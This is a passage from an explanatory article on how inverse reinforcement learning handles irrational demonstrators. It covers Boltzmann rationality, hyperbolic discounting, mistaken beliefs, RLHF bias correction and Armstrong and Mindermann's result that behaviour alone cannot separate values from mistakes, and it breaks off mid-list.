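# Demonstrator irrationality in inverse reinforcement learning

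## How inverse reinforcement learning relies on near-rational behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, written as a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour of a person or other agent, the *demonstrator*, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention uses that range from studying animal behaviour to training machines on tasks whose goals are hard to write down.

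Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms infer what a demonstrator wants from how they behave, so they need an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. Most assume that the demonstrator acts rationally, or nearly so. But people put off unpleasant jobs, give in to temptation and misjudge odds. This demonstrator irrationality is a problem because an algorithm that assumes rationality will conclude that people wanted the results of these actions.

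### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another. For someone walking home from work, the *states* are the street corners and the *actions* are the directions they can walk from each corner. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state. The walker usually reaches the corner they headed for, but sometimes a closed footpath means they end up at a different one. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the demonstrator values it, such as 2 for a warm café and slightly less than zero for a wet pavement. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a café three steps away counts for 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46. A *policy* gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. An optimal policy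 earns the most total discounted reward on average.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave IRL its standard form. The algorithm is given the whole decision process except the reward, along with the demonstrator's policy or, more realistically, a sample of the paths they took. It must find the reward function, and it may assume that the demonstrations are "observed, optimal behavior".

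Optimality turns into a precise condition on the reward. Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state has the name $a_1$. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, gives Ng and Russell's result in this form: the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the symbol on the right means that no entry of the result is negative. $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state to someone who sticks to the policy. Multiplying by $P_{a_1} - P_a$ compares the value of where the chosen action leads, on average, with the value of where the alternative leads. So the condition holds when no other direction would take the walker somewhere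 better, on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition by dropping the reward of the present corner from both sides, since the walker collects it whichever way they turn.

A reward of zero everywhere also passes. Every state then has value zero, so every comparison is a tie and any walk home is optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they used two rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that pass. They favoured rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and capped the size of rewards so that the margin could not grow forever. They also penalised the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero. Both rules fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

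The margin rule depends on rationality even more than the condition does. If the walker took a bad turning by mistake, the algorithm looks for a reward that makes that turning look as good as possible compared with the others. Ng and Russell knew that real demonstrators fall short of optimal, and The Gradient reports that they listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

### Allowing for mistakes

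Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, loosened the condition directly. They wanted outdoor robots to plan routes the way a human expert would, so their method learns weights $w$ on features of a map such as slope and vegetation. For each demonstrated route $y_i$ it imposes the constraint

$$w^\top f(y_i) + \zeta_i \ge \max_{y}\,\big[w^\top f(y) + L_i(y)\big],$$

where $f$ counts the features along a route and $L_i(y)$ grows as the alternative $y$ departs from the demonstration. The demonstrated route must therefore beat very different routes by more than it beats similar ones. The term $\zeta_i$ is slack: it lets a demonstration miss its target, for a penalty. Slack stops one bad route from wrecking the fit, but it carries no account of why the expert went wrong or which errors are likely.

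A probability model supplies some of that. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated each observed action as evidence about the reward. They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximise reward and chooses better actions more often, by the formula

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

This is *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, a demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time.

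Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm starts with a prior, which assigns each possible reward function a probability before any observation, and updates it with each action. An action that is suboptimal under a reward function makes that function less probable, whereas earlier algorithms would have ruled it out. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs in which the demonstrator is flawless and the prior favours rewards near zero.

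Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on simulated demonstrators with two kinds of flaw. One had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimal policy. The other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. On both, the Bayesian method recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The second demonstrator's short-sightedness is a consistent fault, but it was a small one, because Ramachandran and Amir set the planning distance only slightly below the full horizon.

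Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the randomness from single actions to whole paths. Many distributions over routes match a driver's average mileage on each type of road and average number of left turns. They chose the most spread-out one, which has maximum entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those the data require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose three equally good routes lead across town, and two share their first turning. The action-by-action model gives the lone route 50% and the others 25% each, while the path model gives each route a third.

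Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the path model's most likely route overlapped with 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model, 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a simple guess at the fastest route. These scores measure how well each model predicts routes. A driver who avoids a bridge because they wrongly believe it is always jammed looks the same in such data as a driver who dislikes the bridge, and a reward function that penalises the bridge would predict both well.

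Skalse and Abate list three standard *behavioural models*, meaning assumptions about how a reward determines a policy: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a later version of the maximum-entropy idea in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. The Boltzmann model is the easiest of the three to explain, but a demonstrator can still easily violate its assumptions.

### A café, a donut shop and a confident mistake

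Suppose the walker stops each evening at either a café or a donut shop. They value the café at 2 and the donut shop at 1, but the smell of frying is hard to resist, and they choose the donut shop on 80% of evenings. The evening ends there, so $Q^*$ is the reward of the place they chose.

With β = 1, the Boltzmann model expects a person with those values to choose donuts on about 27% of evenings. Faced with 80%, an IRL algorithm keeps the model and changes the values. If $d$ is the value of donuts minus the value of the café, the model gives

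$$P(\text{donuts}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = 0.8, \qquad d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The true difference is −1. The algorithm has the size wrong and, much worse, the sign.

Observing more evenings doesn't correct the estimate. Its standard error after $n$ evenings is roughly $1/\sqrt{n \times 0.8 \times 0.2}$, or 0.79 after 10 evenings and 0.08 after 1,000. After 10 evenings, the true value is about three standard errors from the estimate, and the data don't quite exclude indifference between the two shops. After 1,000, the true value is about thirty standard errors away. Random slips would have averaged out by then, but temptation is a *systematic bias*, an error that pushes the same way each time, so a larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise.

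For general β the estimate is ln 4 / β, which is 2.77 at β = 0.5 and 0.14 at β = 10. It is positive for any positive β, because under the Boltzmann model the action a person takes most often is the one they value most. An estimate of −1 from these evenings would require a β of about −1.39. That value describes someone who favours whatever they value less, so it would predict the person's choices poorly whenever they can't smell donuts.

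β = 1, $d$ = 1.39 and β = 2, $d$ = 0.69 fit the evenings equally well, and under this model no amount of behaviour can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change how policies rank. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve that ranking. Besides scaling, they are potential shaping, which adds and subtracts amounts that cancel out between one state and the next, and moving reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. No combination of these changes can reverse a preference for donuts over the café.

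Ambiguity about a person's rationality can change which shop an algorithm should recommend. Someone who prefers donuts but chooses with ordinary noise and someone who prefers the café but gives in to temptation may both choose donuts on 80% of evenings, yet they should get opposite recommendations. Psychologists have models of such temptation, such as hyperbolic discounting, but an algorithm needs some way to determine that one applies, and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that behaviour alone is not enough. The mismatch between the assumed model and how the person actually chooses is called *misspecification*. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification in any realistic model of human behaviour, so they proved theorems about how much of it the standard models tolerate.

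### Copying a skill and learning a preference

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted machines to learn skills such as highway driving. They said they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions or time spent in the middle lane. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature it produces. If a learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's, it must earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are.

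The learner is guaranteed to do about as well as the person it watched, even if its guess about the reward is completely wrong and the person's behaviour isn't optimal. A machine that copied the walker's evenings would choose donuts 80% of the time and earn an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per evening by the walker's own values, the same as the walker.

Now suppose that the machine is an assistant that infers the walker's reward and then maximises it. It has mistaken the walker's weakness for a preference for donuts, so it orders donuts every evening and gets a true reward of 1, when the best possible is 2. Its *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best policy, is therefore 1 an evening. Copying the walker would give a regret of only 0.8, because the walker reaches the café one evening in five.

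The two uses overlap somewhat. Ng and Russell wanted a reward function because they regarded it as the most "transferable definition of the task". When the environment changes, a machine can work out a new policy from the same reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the environment in which the expert gave the demonstration. If the donut shop moves to the far side of town, a machine that has learned the wrong reward may walk a long way to get something nobody wanted.

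### The same formula in language-model training

The Boltzmann assumption is now part of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer $\sigma_1$ to answer $\sigma_2$ is

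$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(\sigma_1) - r(\sigma_2))}},$$

which is the Boltzmann rule with two options, the same one that got the donuts wrong. Developers typically fix β at a single value for every person and every comparison.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, May 2026) gives each comparison its own β. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability $D$ that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method sets β to the logistic function of $k(\theta - D)$, where θ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for the paper's larger dataset ($k$ = 30, θ = 0.4), a bias score of 0.3 gives a β of about 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives about 0.05, so a suspect judgement has almost no influence on the reward model. The score depends on the answer the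 person chose, so the judgement of someone who isn't misled by a trick question keeps its full weight.

Horter and colleagues simulated the biased judgements. They took questions designed to trigger known biases, paired a correct or least-biased answer with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset with fixed β then picked the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels had favoured it. As with the donut assistant, training against the learned reward turned a frequent error into a nearly constant one. Other fixed values of β did no better. With a separate β for each comparison, the model picked the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training.

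That is a large effect, but Horter and colleagues did not show it with real annotators, whose errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. It also depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, it rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each type of bias so that they could reverse the judge's scores where they were consistently backwards. Finally, each test question had an answer that counted as correct, unlike a choice based on preference, such as coffee or donuts.

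## Modelling known biases and mistaken beliefs

The algorithm in the donut example went wrong because its behavioural model allowed only two explanations for a choice, preference and random error. One remedy is to add the missing explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds temptation and false beliefs, and its algorithm infers these together with the preferences.

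### Plans that change on the way

They modelled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, a model from psychology in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. A larger $k$ means a more impatient person. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, 110 dollars tomorrow feels like 55 today, so the person takes 100 dollars now. But 100 dollars in 30 days feels like 3.23, and 110 dollars in 31 days feels like 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the 100. Any $k$ above 0.1 produces this reversal. Exponential discounting, the usual kind in IRL, never does, because the person compares 100 with 110γ however far away the rewards are, where γ is the daily discount factor.

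Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alice and Beth, who walk through a small town to find lunch. Suppose that both value the café at 2 and donuts at 1, as in the earlier example, and that $k = 1$. The reward for the donut comes on arrival, and the reward for the café meal comes one step later. At the start, a donut shop is 4 steps away and the café is 6 steps away, further along the same road. After discounting, the donut is worth 1/5 = 0.20 and the café 2/8 = 0.25, so Alice sets off for the café. Three steps later, the donut is worth 1/2 = 0.50 and the café 2/5 = 0.40, so she goes in for a donut.

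Alice is a *Naive* agent, so she doesn't foresee that her preferences will change. Beth, a *Sophisticated* agent, knows that the short route would end at the donut shop and takes a detour that avoids it. If the detour adds one step, the café is worth 2/9 ≈ 0.22 to her at the start, more than the 0.20 for the donut she would otherwise get. If there were no detour, Beth would go straight to the nearest donut shop, unless she valued the café enough to know that she would resist the donut, which with these numbers means a value above 2.5.

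Formally, both agents follow the Boltzmann rule, with the expected utility

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',\,d+1}[a']\big].$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the undiscounted utility of an action, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the agent expects to take there. The Naive agent predicts $a'$ with the delay $d+1$, as if its later self would weigh everything from today's point of view. The Sophisticated agent predicts $a'$ with a delay of 0, which is how its later self will choose.

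### Inferring the bias along with the preference

An observer sees only the walk. Evans and colleagues describe a possible walker by a list $\theta$ of five things: the walker's beliefs about the town, the utilities, the discount constant $k$, the amount of noise, and a type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated). Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta),$$

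where $a_{0:T}$ is the observed sequence of actions. They gave each item a uniform prior over a bounded range, divided the ranges into a grid and calculated the probability of every combination.

Under the model, Alice's walk implies that she either moves very erratically or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than donuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. In the example above, with donuts worth 1 and little noise, the café must be worth between 1.6 and 2.5.

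Beth may also have taken the detour because it passes a closed noodle shop that she thought was open. If the observer doesn't know what she believed, the model keeps both possibilities and links them, so that the more certain she was that the shop was open, the more she must have liked noodles.

In the most telling example, one person takes three walks, ending at a donut shop twice and making Beth's detour to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that this person prefers the café, which leaves substantial uncertainty, as seems right after three walks. Someone who prefers the café might easily give in to temptation on two walks, but someone who prefers donuts has little reason to make the detour. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

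### Checking the model against people's judgement

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk. They had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

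The second experiment removed those hints and asked participants to write their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. They mentioned temptation less often than simple preferences and false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about a closer donut shop. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. It also ranked temptation lower, because even a Naive or Sophisticated agent takes these walks only if its utilities fall in a narrow range.

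In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three walks and judged which place the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the café, with a 95% interval of ±7 points. That interval looks too narrow, because the usual formula for 27 people out of 50 gives a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of about ±14. With either interval, the result is compatible with the model's 59%, but also with participants guessing at random.

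The other weakness is that the benchmark is other people's judgement, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences against which to check the participants or the model. Agreement shows that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but both could be making the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

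Even a correct model of discounting leaves a problem that more data can't solve. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16) and later enjoy the benefits (30). With $k = 1$, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so a Naive agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home without exercising.

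A second person might enjoy buying memberships (1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get nothing from it afterwards. The values that drive their choices are again 1 at the start and −1 at the gym, so a Naive agent with these rewards behaves identically, including its noise. A patient adviser should tell the first person to exercise and the second to go home. Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly every environment where episodes have a bounded length, for any true reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. The one exception is when both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a delay of one step.

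Evans and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by attaching utilities only to restaurants. A prior could also reduce it by assigning a low probability to people who love buying memberships. Inference would then rely on the prior to tell the two people apart, because their behaviour doesn't distinguish them.

### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Alice and Beth might be wrong about which shops are open, but they know where each street leads. People can also be wrong about the transition dynamics, meaning what their actions do. Someone who underestimates how far a car slides on ice will brake too late, and an algorithm that assumes they know how far it slides may infer that they wanted to slide.

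Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to recover such beliefs from behaviour. They assumed that a person acts nearly optimally in the world as the person imagines it. For a task $i$ with reward $R_i$, the value the person sees in an action is then

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big],$$

where $T$ is the dynamics the person believes in and $V_i$ is a smoothed maximum of the action values in the next state. Ordinary IRL sets $T$ to the true dynamics and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks whose rewards they know and solve for the $T$ that makes the person's actions most probable. They then keep this $T$ and pass it to an IRL algorithm, which infers the reward on new tasks.

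The method therefore requires a first set of tasks in which the person's goals are known. One task is not enough, because its data could be explained trivially by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same and that someone knows, or can learn, the true dynamics. For the driver in the earlier section who avoids a bridge because they think it is always jammed, a suitable first set would be trips to appointments whose place and time the observer knows. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

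A simulated test of reward learning used a 7-by-7 grid and a user with mixed-up controls, who might press "left" and move down. Standard IRL with the true dynamics failed to learn the user's reward. The same IRL algorithm learned it accurately when it instead used the user's beliefs about the dynamics, which had first been estimated from known tasks. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

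Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most players crashed often. Their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, with weaker forces, than in the real one. The researchers used this finding to build an assistant that infers where the player expects a key press to take the craft, then chooses the action that takes it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less, and both differences were large and statistically significant. On a 7-point scale, average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

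This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs are useful, but the study didn't test whether IRL can recover an unknown reward from real people, since everyone was trying to land between the flags. It also doesn't show that players believed the game was slower, because they may have understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the true dynamics may plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

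### Things the demonstrator doesn't notice

A driver who understands ice may still not notice the patch ahead. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled a driver who picks a few objects to attend to and plans as if the others weren't there. The driver is more likely to pick a set of objects if it leads to a good plan, if it is small, and if it suits the driver's habits, such as always noticing traffic cones or tending to ignore ice. The algorithm estimates the strength of these habits and, like the first stage of Reddy and colleagues' method, assumes that the reward is known.

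In a simple grid world, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and gave the algorithm 125 trips from each. It recovered the drivers' habits of attention well for ice and cones, but not for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver attends to the cars that matter, whatever their habits, which makes the habit hard to infer from behaviour.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver who ignores ice by inferring a reward for driving on it. They gave the IRL algorithm the true reward and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, the noise, and the discount factor. The closest imitation was noisier than the real driver and sometimes never reached the goal. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the imitation crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. They picked this scenario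 to show that such failures can happen, so it isn't evidence of how common they are.

A more realistic test used ten traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and 215 simulated drivers with different habits. The algorithm reliably recovered each driver's habits from 80 trips, which total about 12 minutes of driving. The other cars followed paths recorded on real roads, but the drivers being analysed were all simulated with the same model of attention that the algorithm assumes. Human drivers also shift their attention during a trip, which this model doesn't allow.

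### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's bias can help as well as hinder an attempt to learn what they want. In one of their simulated worlds, a person walks on slippery ice between two rewards, one above and one below, with a hole nearby. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, and falling into the hole carries a penalty of 10. Near the hole, a rational person moves away from it whether the larger reward is above or below, so this move doesn't show which one they want. An optimist heads straight for the larger reward, so a single step is enough to identify it.

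Chan and colleagues model optimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is how good the outcome is, and rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1. The optimist in this example has $\omega = 3.16$. If one outcome is worse than another by 10, its odds relative to the other shrink by a factor of $e^{31.6}$, or about 50 trillion, so the optimist practically ignores the hole.

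Behaviour is informative when it varies with the reward. Suppose an observer knows someone prefers the café to donuts, but not whether by 1, 2 or 3 units of reward. A perfectly rational person goes to the café every time in all three cases, while a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 goes 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so with enough visits the observer can tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely.

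One study tested about eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. All but one, a distorted sense of gains and losses, had some setting that revealed more about the demonstrator's reward than rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a demonstrator who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about which one they had. A demonstrator who planned only 3 steps ahead would sometimes leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this difference in behaviour halved the algorithm's average error (measured by log loss).

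All of these demonstrators were simulated, and the algorithm was told exactly which bias each one had. When it wrongly modelled the bias as ordinary noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Behaviour can also be informative without being good for the demonstrator. The optimist, for example, will sometimes fall into the hole.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

The methods above treat a person's biases and beliefs as fixed during observation. But someone who has just moved to a new town may spend weeks trying places before they know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each visit.

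Their weaker assumption is that the newcomer's average regret shrinks towards zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_a R^*(a) - R^*(a_t)\Big] \to 0,$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward and $a_t$ is the choice on evening $t$. The observer can then find the best option by a very simple rule: assume that the newcomer's latest choice is their favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who followed this advice would have a total regret at most 1 higher than the newcomer's own.

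An algorithm may never learn the rest of the reward. Suppose the newcomer goes to the café on the first evening and every evening after that. Their regret is zero whether they love the café and hate everything else or like every place equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward. An assistant would need such an estimate if the café closed and it had to suggest somewhere else.

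The observer can infer more from a Boltzmann learner, a newcomer who follows the Boltzmann rule using estimates of each place's value that approach the truth. The observer counts visits and infers the difference in value between any two places with the calculation from the donut example. The newcomer's early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the evenings, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining error. The observer needs to know β and must wait until the newcomer has tried every option. Even then, the observer learns only the differences between values, which are enough to rank the places and suggest a second choice.

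The calculation works because this learner's errors fade, but a biased learner's errors may not. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learners with confirmation bias, who tend to experience a bad result as a good one if they expected it to be good. The paper proves that, for some starting beliefs, such a learner has a real chance of settling permanently on a worse option. In a simulation with four options, the biased learner's total regret after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of an unbiased learner.

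Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only actions cannot detect a simpler bias that doesn't depend on expectations. For example, someone who fails to notice half the good meals they eat behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a town where good meals are half as common.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose if the observer can interfere, for example by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased learner soon gives up on that option, while a biased one keeps going back. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart about 95% of the time. Biechy and colleagues consider even that far too disruptive for real users, and they argue that nobody should fabricate results for people. The test can also fail completely for a simpler bias, in which a person overlooks good outcomes but still notices every bad one.

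## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

In all of these methods, a researcher decides beforehand what kind of mistake to look for, such as impatience or a false belief about ice. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that even unlimited data and computing power would not let researchers avoid this step by having an algorithm work out the mistakes and the values together from behaviour.

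Christiano imagined an observer who has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. This version of the problem is "easy" because there is nothing left to learn about the person's behaviour, yet Christiano thought researchers had made very little headway on it.

The table predicts the person's choices perfectly, so an AI that acts on it will choose as they do, including choosing donuts on 80% of evenings. To do better, the AI must know which of those choices are mistakes. Engineers normally compare models by how accurately they predict, but that can't show whether the person likes donuts or gives in to temptation, because a model based on either explanation can reproduce the whole table.

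Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that cognitive science might show that the question of what a brain optimises is badly posed. Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, so the most principled answer may be "reproductive success", which isn't what people hope an AI will find.

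### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah republished Christiano's essay in a series that argued against *ambitious value learning*. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes this as learning a utility function (a score for outcomes, much like a reward function) that captures what people care about. An AI more capable than people could then maximise that function and make the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah assumed unlimited data, including how a person would act in any simulated world with false memories of how they got there, and still thought ambitious value learning was probably the wrong aim.

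*Future directions for ambitious value learning* sums up the case. An AI must account for people's mistakes to outperform them. It can't infer both their mistakes and their values without extra assumptions, and people are so complicated that any specific model of their mistakes will be wrong somewhere. Settling for human-level performance is not a stable alternative, because companies have a financial incentive to build systems that exceed it. Keeping the AI uncertain about the utility function doesn't help either, because once it has taken in all the available evidence, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single function.

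Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the alternative, a narrow learner that picks up the smaller goals someone is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment, and helps with those. An ambitious learner would know the person's long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. The narrow learner needs only a rough model of the mistakes people make with appointments, and the person can still notice a wrong date. But it also adopts goals that are themselves mistakes, so if the walker asks for directions to the donut shop, a narrow assistant gives them.

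Shah didn't consider the ambitious version hopeless, since a utility function might be good enough without being exactly right. But he acknowledged in the discussion of his essay that there may be no single true utility function to find if different life experiences would have given a person different values.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this difficulty formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, foresight and bias. An observer with full knowledge of the policy $\pi$ looks for a compatible pair, meaning any $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

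**Theorem.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

**Proof.** Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

That planner is a trick, but several more natural pairs also fit the donut buyer:

- They prefer the café, and their planner gives in to temptation.
- They prefer donuts, and their planner is rational apart from some noise.
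- They dislike donuts, and their planner tends to pick whatever they like less, as with a negative β in the Boltzmann model.
- They don't care where they go, and their planner repeats a habit.

Watching the person in new situations doesn't separate their values from their mistakes either. Suppose they choose the café whenever the wind carries the smell of frying away. Temptation could explain this, but so could a reward function that depends on the state, since a rational person who enjoys donuts only when they can smell them would do the same. Some other ambiguities in IRL are less serious because they disappear if the observer watches an optimal demonstrator in enough environments.

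In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and nobody can calculate it without $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Evans and colleagues could infer preferences because they supplied one, which allowed only three types of planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also asked how much an AI could lose by acting in this ignorance. They used a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with a corrupted reward signal. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then for any policy $\pi$ the AI follows,

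$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R),$$

where Reg is regret. In other words, some reward function gives the AI at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have.

To see why, take any reward function $R$ and its negative. Let $B$ and $W$ be the best and worst totals that any policy earns under $R$, and let $v$ be the total that $\pi$ earns under $R$. The regret of $\pi$ is $B - v$ under $R$ and $v - W$ under $-R$. These two regrets add up to $B - W$, so at least one of them is $(B - W)/2$ or more. Choosing the $R$ with the largest $B - W$ gives the bound.

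With only a café and a donut shop, the worst possible regret is 2 an evening. An assistant that chooses by coin toss each evening risks an average regret of 1, and one that favours either shop risks more. These are worst cases, and judging how likely they are would again require a prior over planners.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, is not enough to separate a demonstrator's values from their mistakes. Researchers usually rely on this principle when many explanations fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and a scientist picks a smooth one.

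They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a million random digits have high complexity because the program more or less has to list them.

They then built three absurd pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns $\pi$ regardless.
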